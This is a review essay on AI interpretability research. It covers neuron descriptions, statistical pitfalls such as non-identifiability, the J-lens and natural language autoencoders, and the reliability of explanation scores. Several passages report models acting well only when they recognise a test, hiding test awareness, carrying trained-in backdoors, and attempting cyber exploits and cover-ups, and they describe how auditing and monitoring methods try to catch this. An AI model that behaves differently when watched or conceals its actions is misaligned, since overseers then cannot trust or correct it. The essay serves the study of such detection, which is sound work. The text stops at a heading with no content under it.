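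Explaining how a model processes a single token can require more descriptions than a person can keep in mind. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer for each token, so in a model with 40 such layers, explaining one token would mean consulting 12,800 descriptions. The number grows with model size. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, even though it needs a smaller share of its neurons (21.5% versus 37.9%). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistical habits, cites studies finding that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components.

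Cammarata would leave much of this work to AI agents, which can run experiments on a scale that people can't. He also argues for treating each neuron and circuit differently rather than reducing a network to a few numbers. A person would then ask about one behaviour and get a short answer based on the relevant entries. This seems a good reply to the worry about length if the question has a short answer.

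Some sceptics doubt that short descriptions of a model's parts usually explain its behaviour. They cite computational irreducibility, the idea that for some complex systems there is no quicker way to predict what they will do than to run them. If a model is like this, even a perfect list of descriptions would offer no shortcut to predicting its exact behaviour. But people rarely need to predict exact behaviour. A weak chess player can predict that a strong program will win without being able to predict its next move. Irreducibility alone can't settle whether the properties that matter for safety, such as never deceiving users, are also predictable without the details.

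### Many explanations for the same evidence

The dead salmon in the position paper's title comes from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the usual analysis. Areas of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

The mistake was not correcting for multiple comparisons. A brain scan consists of thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If researchers test 10,000 volumes and accept a 5% chance of a false positive in each, they should expect about 500 false positives even if there is nothing to find. The same can happen with networks. In *The Dead Salmons*, without a correction, some internal measurements of a language model with random weights correlate with whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

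A standard correction would remove those false positives. The paper focuses more on non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Analyzing the same evidence more carefully therefore doesn't help to choose between them.

One source of the problem is underspecification, which mainly affects methods that predict. Suppose a neuron fires on "violin", "viola" and "cello". "String instruments" and "instruments of the orchestra" both predict this perfectly, so they get the same score on any test passages that mention only those three. The two phrases give different predictions for guitars and trumpets, but if an explainer has seen neither, its choice between them reflects its own biases more than anything in the neuron.

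Overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene on the model. It occurs when several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour, so that switching one off changes nothing because another takes over. Imagine a model that answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, and in which either of two neurons, A and B, is enough to produce the answer. Three explanations make these predictions about whether the model will still say "Paris":

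| Neurons left on | What happens | "A does it" | "B does it" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A only | yes | yes | no | yes |
| B only | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Neither | no | no | no | no |

When either of two parts of a model, A or B, can produce the correct answer without the other, sound experiments can lead researchers to three wrong conclusions. One who switches off everything except A will see the model answer correctly and may conclude that A is responsible. Another may conclude the same about B after switching off everything except B. A third, who switches off only A, will see no change and may conclude that A does nothing.

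### Explanations as surrogate models

*The Dead Salmons* proposes to treat an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that should answer certain questions about the network correctly. Researchers have to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they will allow, and a measure of error. They can then calculate the expected error of an explanation e:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

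D measures error. An explanation is best if it has the lowest L, and the task is identifiable if only one explanation does, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore.

In the Paris example, let D be 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. If the only questions are the top and bottom rows of the table, all three explanations have an L of 0, so these questions can't distinguish them. With all four rows, "A does it" and "B does it" each have an L of ¼, while "either is enough" still has an L of 0. The remedy for overdetermination is therefore a richer set of questions. But if the method allows only explanations that name a single neuron, the two that remain are tied at ¼, and more data will not break the tie. The paper uses the term "residual risk" for the lowest error that any allowed explanation can reach. A high residual risk means that the allowed explanations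 are of the wrong kind.

This applies directly to automated interpretability, where the questions are usually about when a unit is active, the allowed explanations are short phrases, and a scorer measures the error. A catalogue with one phrase per unit cannot record that either of two units is enough, because that is a fact about the two together.

Preferring simple explanations does not always help choose between them, because "A does it" and "B does it" are equally simple. The paper also cites searches of small networks that found many incompatible circuits, all of them accurate and minimal.

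It asks researchers to state which questions an explanation is meant to answer, report the residual risk and the uncertainty, and list all the explanations that fit if the evidence can't separate them. For the violin neuron, that would mean publishing both phrases. It also asks them to run the same analysis on a null model, a comparison system that lacks whatever they claim to have found. Examples include the same network with random weights, a network with one block reset, a partly trained version, or the real network with shuffled labels. Each rules out something different. If shuffled labels give the same result, for instance, the finding doesn't depend on the labels.

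Some of the tests take no more than one extra run of the model. With B draws from the null, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). If the real result beats all 20 randomized versions, p is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Cost therefore doesn't justify leaving the tests out. Passing one is only a minimum requirement, though, because the description "string instruments" could easily beat every null model and still give the wrong prediction for the guitar.

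The optimists' best reply is that a network is unusually easy to experiment on. An agent can write one sentence about a guitar and another about a trumpet, and find out which description is right. *The Dead Salmons* likewise notes that researchers have full access to networks and can intervene on them as they like, which is rarely true of a brain. Underspecification looks like a serious objection to explainers that work from a fixed set of passages, but a much weaker one to agents that run experiments. Even an agent can test only the alternatives it thinks of, though.

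Overdetermination is harder to remove, because the number of combinations to test grows very quickly. With 20 neurons that might back each other up, there are over a million ways to switch some of them off. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, as expected if the fact has several routes to the output. They also found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher who found only some of them would still be roughly right about the subject, even if wrong about which neurons were necessary.

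Facts may be an easy case, because all the routes to "Paris" are likely to concern France, capitals or cities. A model might refuse a dangerous request either because it detects the danger or because it detects that it is being tested. If both routes are active during a test, a researcher could find either one and see the same refusal, but only the route based on danger would still work after the model is released.

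### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. *The Dead Salmons* cites several studies in which language models' explanations of their own answers were plausible but often not faithful.

The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. "Cats and cars" was a plausible description in 2020, and "V shapes" is plausible now. The second is preferable because images that suppress the neuron support it, not because it sounds neater.

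A faithful explanation can be implausible, or at least unsatisfying, if the neuron responds to something people have no word for. An explainer that always returns a fluent phrase will hide such cases. Language models produce plausible text easily, so a description's fluency is almost no evidence that it is right. The method also relies on the explaining model being honest, because a dishonest one could write plausible descriptions that conceal what a neuron does.

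### Naming parts and understanding a model

In reply to Cammarata, Jacob Hilton, vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. He also objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of interpretability research. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports this in a summary of MIT Technology Review's article, without saying what the figure counts.

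Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job could both be right, because they may measure different things. Goodfire's results on open models would be strong evidence against Hilton's figure if he meant the share of neurons that researchers could describe, but weak evidence if he meant the share of a model's behaviour that they can explain from input to output. ARC's goals make the second reading more likely. *Returning to ARC*, a post by its executive director, describes the agenda as finding mechanistic explanations for the behaviour of networks and then using them to detect and address misalignment. In any case, researchers have no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so 0.01% is probably best read as "almost nothing".

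Others share Hilton's general view, though the number is unusual. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign about the dangers of AI, quotes Leo Gao, then an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, as saying in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". It also reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all acknowledged this lack of understanding. These statements predate the latest work on neurons, so they don't assess it.

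Naming the parts of a network is not enough to explain it, as a comparison with software shows. In the reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters returns to the 2021 goal of Elhage and colleagues, which was to turn a network into something like readable source code and perhaps to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appears. Suppose someone has recovered the names of all the variables in a bank's loan program, including "income", "debt" and "approved". The program might approve a loan when income is greater than debt, or when it is smaller, and the names would be the same in both cases. Similarly, two networks could contain neurons with identical descriptions and behave in opposite ways because the connections between the neurons differ.

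Cammarata wants researchers to go beyond naming neurons and study them together with their circuits. He describes his retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. Tigges and colleagues also define what a neuron does by its role in circuits. If a network is like a program, this work begins to recover its statements as well as its variables. But a circuit around one neuron is a small part of a network, and InceptionV1 only classifies images. Neither result shows that researchers can combine such circuits into an account of how a large language model behaves.

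Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, but he is sympathetic to the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he writes that its success stories are multiplying and that he is still surprised when people dismiss it. He commented on the essay in October. Since then, Goodfire has published its measurements, and Shone and Dunlap have tested neurons by switching them off or moving their outputs to other layers, so the claim that individual neurons are readable now has more evidence behind it.

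Potts also said that the essay does not make the underlying problems any easier, and the new measurements help less on this point. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind likewise found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. If neurons are readable, researchers can skip training a sparse autoencoder and start with the neurons themselves, but they still have to work out how thousands of them combine on every token.

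## The case for reading a model at a higher level instead

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once had the long-term goal of working out how a network's parts combine, but both have since turned mostly to other work. They think researchers can answer many urgent questions about a model without cataloguing its parts, by finding one direction, a list of words or a paragraph of text that bears on the question.

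### Why two teams changed course

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained that they no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely because they were disappointed with the progress they and others had made. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda that year, summed up Nanda's view as that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda and his colleagues put it more mildly in the post, where they call reverse-engineering one bet among several and say they can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment.

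They list several obstacles. The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders shows no sign of going away. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes experiments misleading, as in the "Paris" example. And much of the behaviour that matters for safety now comes from models that write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns, a process far more complicated than the computation behind one token.

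Goodfire's results have since weakened the part of the case that rests on reconstruction error. This error doesn't arise when analyzing neurons, because the output of an MLP layer is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions. But the results do little to address self-repair or long tasks.

The DeepMind team now starts with a problem it thinks must be solved before artificial general intelligence arrives. It then chooses a proxy task, a test on today's models that gives objective feedback on progress. One such task is to discover a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. Another is to predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designs new ones only when those fail.

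Advocates of reading a model at a higher level mainly cite Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, run before the model's release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team then used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting one, to change what the model writes. They derived a vector for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

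Lindsey's team did this with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Despite years of work on sparse autoencoders, directions from them did no better than the simple vector, and DeepMind had already cut back its autoencoder research after similar disappointments. But the 8% is hard to interpret. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. The subtraction could also have disturbed the model in some unrelated way, and the DeepMind team describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

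Proxy tasks can mislead, as the DeepMind team admits. A lie detector that reacts only to phrases like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss any serious deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that making every method compete with simple baselines selects for methods that beat the baselines, whether or not they produce any understanding. A reader commenting under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories.

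That seems a good reason for the whole field not to change course at once. It is a weaker objection to DeepMind's proposal, because the team accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. Newton could not have said what uses mechanics would have, but he could test it against the orbits of the planets.

A year later Anthropic's team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. It now favours research that is likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

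One reason is that people may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have already directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team is working to monitor for misalignment that a model does not put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. It is also doing basic research on how models think and generalize.

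These reasons are more about urgency than feasibility. They would hold even if Cammarata is right that neurons are clean, because an investigator who has to explain last week's incident can't wait for a map of the whole model.

### Which words a model is ready to say

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in the July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The tool takes the residual stream at a middle layer and lists the words that the stream disposes the model to say, now or later in the text.

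A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final layer's stream would change if a number in the stream at layer ℓ rose slightly. Because attention carries information forward, a change at position t can also affect later positions t′. The researchers compute the slopes for all these pairs of positions on 1,000 prompts and take the average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t

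This gives one matrix for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's own last steps, which rescale the vector and turn it into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to convert its final stream into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In effect, the single matrix J_ℓ replaces all the layers after ℓ. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ. It therefore assumes that every layer stores information in the same form as the last one, and its readings of earlier layers are mostly gibberish.

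A made-up example shows what the averaging does. Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, the activation is (2, 1), and the final scores for "spider" and "cat" are the first and second numbers. On one prompt, the later layers keep the first number and multiply the second by 3, giving (2, 3), so "cat" scores higher. On another, they keep the first number and multiply the second by −3, giving (2, −3). Averaging over both prompts cancels the second number's effect and gives (2, 0). Ignoring the rescaling, the lens gives "spider" 88% and "cat" 12%. The activation promotes "spider" on both prompts, but its effect on "cat" depends on how the later layers use it.

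In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply". As the model wrote the numbers from one to five, the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness". Neither "halfway" nor "done" appears in the prompt or the answer. In the last few layers, the lens showed the next token of the output instead of these words.

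A list of suggestive words could still be a by-product that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also suppressed what they call the J-space, the part of the activations that a few J-lens words can account for. The model still wrote fluently but struggled to do more complex reasoning without writing out the steps. This resembles the global workspace in the paper's title, which comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

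A training experiment gives stronger evidence. The team trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in the same situations when nobody interrupted it, though the training never directly rewarded that. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing them undid most of the improvement, so they did correspond to something that affected the model's behaviour.

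In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit in one token. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. It also gives words without context. "Fake" might mean that the model has classified its situation as a test or that it has detected a forged document in the prompt, and a researcher has to work out which.

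Some of the noise comes from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that certain token positions contribute very noisy slopes that spoil the average. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests it was more reliable at showing the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. If they are right, an ordinary J-lens reading may omit a word only because of noise.

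### Turning a whole activation into text

A few separate words can't easily express a thought like "this user probably grew up speaking Russian". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that writes paragraphs. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is ordinary English instead of a list of active dictionary entries.

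The method uses two networks, both made from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive the vector for a word, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to produce the original activation h. Training tries to make the average squared error small:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets.

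Plain copies of the model don't work, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train both networks on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to the token in question. During the main training, a penalty limits how far the verbalizer's writing drifts from what it was after this first stage.

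They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished autoencoders score 0.6 to 0.8. The summaries alone give a baseline of about 0.3 to 0.4, so a fair part of the score can come from describing only the text the model has read, without describing what the model is doing with it.

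The paper's main results come from auditing. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to diagnose a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause more often than agents without one, and could succeed even without seeing the data behind the misbehaviour.

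In the Opus audit, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, and similar descriptions preceded switches to other languages. This led the researchers to look at the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. The faulty data are evidence that doesn't depend on the descriptions.

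The researchers also tested whether they could change behaviour by editing a description. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat").

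The descriptions also contain false statements. If a text mentions a dynasty, for instance, the verbalizer may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually still have the right theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, so they read for themes. False statements about what the model intends are much harder to catch than a wrong king, which a reader can easily check against the text.

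### Whether text that rebuilds an activation explains it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to judging a description by whether the activation can be rebuilt from it. Successful rebuilding shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it is true or describes what the activation does. Similarly, a library shelfmark identifies a book without describing its plot.

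In an earlier experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation led to a prediction about the model's output that could have proved false. In a natural language autoencoder, by contrast, the same training process shapes both the description and the network that checks it.

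Because the two networks are trained together, they could develop a private code. If the verbalizer always wrote "King Henry" for activations about a certain dynasty, the reconstructor would learn to rebuild those activations from that name, and the false name would not lower the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nothing in the objective forces a description to be readable or to relate in meaning to the activation. The first-stage training and the penalty keep the text in fluent English, but fluent sentences can be false. Rewording a description would reveal a code that depends on exact phrasing, because the reconstruction would then fail, but it would not reveal a false claim that the reconstructor can still use after rewording.

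This problem is milder for descriptions of single units, because the scorer is normally a separate model that was not trained on the explainer's labels and so has to interpret the words in their usual sense.

The original paper contains part of an answer. It backs up each case study with another method, such as changing the prompt or inspecting training data, and recommends autoencoders mainly for generating hypotheses. For that purpose, a description only needs to be right often enough to be worth checking. Editing the couplet is also a test by intervention, much like the one with Texas and California.

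Šekrst and Geld acknowledge the extra evidence but think it supports less than it seems to. To check the findings about test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared test transcripts with real conversations and rewrote prompts to be more realistic. The descriptions mentioned testing less often for the real conversations and the more realistic prompts. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern. This is a good objection to calling the activation a "belief". It may matter less to an auditor if the activation also changes how the model behaves, which steering can test.

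Critics worry most about readers who never see the technical caveats. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". A regulator who takes this literally might treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence. The second mistake seems more dangerous, because the method can leave out a great deal.

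### What an account of the units could catch

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and each of Anthropic's autoencoders reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The J-lens covers more layers, but only what the model is disposed to put into words. A catalogue of units would also have gaps, but it would at least list the units nobody has explained, while a fluent paragraph doesn't show what it leaves out.

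Another problem is that nobody can trace which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write what it did, as *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out. For example, if the description of a refusal mentions both danger and a possible test, it doesn't show which of them led the model to refuse. With units, a researcher could follow each signal to the output and switch each one off separately. Steering with edited descriptions allows a rougher version of the same experiment, though the rabbit example suggests that it often fails.

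The most serious gap in reading activations concerns behaviour that hasn't happened yet. Activations exist only while a model is processing text. If a backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, and the auditors never type that phrase, their readings may contain no trace of the backdoor, even though the weights that implement it are always present.

Anthropic still does some of this work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project from its fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They used models with known hidden behaviours, including backdoors, and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they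 tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how.

Even so, Shone and Dunlap did not need a complete inventory, because comparing two versions of a model leaves only the neurons that changed to explain. They also used J-lens readings to help choose neurons, so the two approaches can work together. But the comparison requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, which outside auditors often don't have. If the behaviour came from the original training, there may be no clean earlier version, and the auditors would have to search far more of the model.

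## Does a high score show that an explanation is right?

Both sides of the debate cite scores as evidence. OpenAI's low scores in 2023 suggested that neurons are too tangled to explain, while Goodfire's 95% on a detection test suggests that they are not. Both conclusions assume that a score measures the quality of an explanation. Four recent studies tested that assumption and found three problems. Explanations can score about as well for an untrained network as for a trained one. The score for a single unit can vary widely when researchers repeat the test. And a rule that doesn't use the explanation can outscore an AI model that does.

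These faults matter for different reasons. Suppose a unit in an untrained network fires on the word "papers". The explanation "the word *papers*" is correct and deserves a high score, but the score isn't evidence that the network has learned anything. An unstable score might be right on average but still mislead anyone who uses it to pick out particular units. If a rule can get a high score without using the explanation, a wrong explanation might get one too.

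### Untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of each model. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and either kept or replaced the vectors that represent the tokens. They sampled 100 learned features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing.

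Heap and colleagues used the AUROC, which is the probability that the scorer rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. The trained version had a clearer lead in the smallest models, and they note that earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. This trend is a concern because the method is meant to explain large models.

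Scores fell to near chance in a control experiment. The team kept the trained model but gave it a new random vector every time a token appeared, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

That control also hints at what happens in the random versions. A random network still assigns each token a fixed vector, and its layers are still fixed functions, so "papers" leaves a similar trace wherever it occurs. An autoencoder can find that trace. Random layers can also preserve sparse structure in their input. If an input x is a sum of a few directions, written x = Dz with most of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

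Wx = (WD)z

This is a sum of different directions, but the same few entries of z are active. Heap and colleagues show in toy networks that random layers may even make their input look sparser, but they do not determine how much this contributes to the scores.

Many features of the random networks therefore detect just one word each. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one fires on "papers" and another on "trainers". The explainer's description of the "trainers" feature also included units of measurement and abbreviations for technical standards, although the top examples had only the word "trainers" in common. A scorer can still do well with such a description because it includes the right word.

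To measure how far a feature depends on one word, the team used entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but it was generally lower in the random versions and did not show the same rise. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and a high score. These features responded to many different words, and a short description still covered those words.

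So training does make a difference, but the average score doesn't show it. Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average can come from a long list of word detectors, which don't require a trained model. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

The scores also depended surprisingly little on the autoencoder. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the team trained a very small one, with twice as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions and four of them active at a time. It was clearly worse at reconstructing activations, but its explanations scored about the same.

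### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and interfered with the autoencoder instead. Their autoencoders have two sets of weights. The encoder determines when and how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt vector. The team froze one set or the other at random values. In a milder version, called soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

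They trained these autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. GPT-4o mini then explained 200 features from each autoencoder, and a second copy used each explanation to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did. The predictions had an average accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.87 for the soft-frozen one. Other standard tests gave similarly small gaps. On a test of how well a single feature can identify a given concept, the fully trained version scored 0.72 and the best frozen one 0.69. On a test of editing facts in the model by changing features, the soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

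Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests does not prove that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. For the explanation scores, the two numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. An explanation describes when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen version left the encoder free to learn, so there is little reason to expect a much lower score. When the team froze the encoder, which makes the pattern of firing random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

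Training can also change a direction substantially while leaving it with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point. The direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with some perpendicular direction that training favours, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen directions are far from purely random. The interpretability scores also come from a single training run.

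The experiment does show that a good explanation score gives little information about the decoder. Someone might see a feature labeled "legal terms" and add its decoder direction to the model's activations to make the model write about law. But the score measures only whether the feature fires on legal terms, so the direction could be largely arbitrary.

The team also ran a test on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They made up 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated data with about 20 of them active at a time. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with exactly 3,200 entries and the right level of sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

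The designs mainly found the most common directions. The rarest true directions were active about once in 300,000 samples, and training minimizes average error, so missing one of them barely raises that error. When the researchers made every direction equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. Another design, BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

The made-up concepts were independent of one another, unlike real ones, and TopK's advantage disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues tested a real model. The test still shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from directions that are mostly not the ones that produced them. Researchers could therefore explain every entry in its dictionary correctly without describing the model's own concepts. Explanations of neurons avoid this particular problem because neurons are parts of the model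 itself.

### The same unit tested twice

If some features really are easier to explain than others, a feature that scores well on one set of passages should also score well on another. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this with learned features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model. They changed one thing at a time and scored the same features again:

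- the corpus, which was general web text in two cases, Wikipedia in another and computer code in the last
- the random draw of ten passages from the hundred that activate the feature most
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, using the original explanation and three paraphrases

They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

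The variance between features shows how much features differ from one another, and the variance within features shows how much one feature's score changes from run to run. If the first is 0.03 and the second 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, and three-quarters of the variation reflects lasting differences between features. If the numbers are the other way round, it is 0.25. The researchers count values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. These are their results, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

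| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

An estimate can fall slightly below zero when features differ no more than they would from noise. The low values for corpus are partly to be expected, since a feature for computer code may have little to respond to in an encyclopedia. No similar reason explains the variation between draws of passages. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Comparing the explanations would not have revealed this variation.

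Instability matters most to researchers who study only the best-explained features. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore took the ten highest-scoring features from each of two runs, A and B, and measured their overlap:

J = (features in both A and B) / (features in A or B)

If two lists of k features were picked at random from N, their overlap J would be about k / (2N − k). With 250 features and k = 10, that is 10/490, or about 0.02, and the lists would share fewer than one feature on average. The researchers divide the real overlap by this chance value. On Apertus, when only the wording changed, the overlap was about 43 times chance for simulation and detection, close to the maximum of about 50. When the passages changed, it was near or below chance for both tests, so another draw of passages would have given an almost entirely different ten "most interpretable" features.

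The four choices in the table also make scores less reliable for comparing autoencoders. Together they accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did, in every test and for both models. Design accounted for 15% of the variation for detection on Apertus and at most 3% elsewhere. When the researchers compared designs with everything else held fixed, the scores differed only slightly, and a design that did better on one test often did no better on another. If two papers use different text and different explainers, the difference between their scores may not reflect any difference between their autoencoders. A comparison within one paper is safer, because it can use the same text for both autoencoders and average over many features.

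Some of the scores probably reflect this particular set-up. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Each average covers more than 200 features, so independent sampling errors should have nearly cancelled out, and such a large difference suggests that something affected whole draws at once. The published prompt also calls for one number per text from the simulator, although the paper describes a prediction for every token. Fuzzing scores averaged only about 0.55, barely above chance, so there were few differences between features for a later run to reproduce.

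Detection is less open to these objections, but its scores were also unreliable when the passages changed. Each score was based on ten activating and ten non-activating passages, while Paulo and colleagues had used 100 of each in their tests, so using more passages may partly fix the problem.

### Earning the score by counting marks

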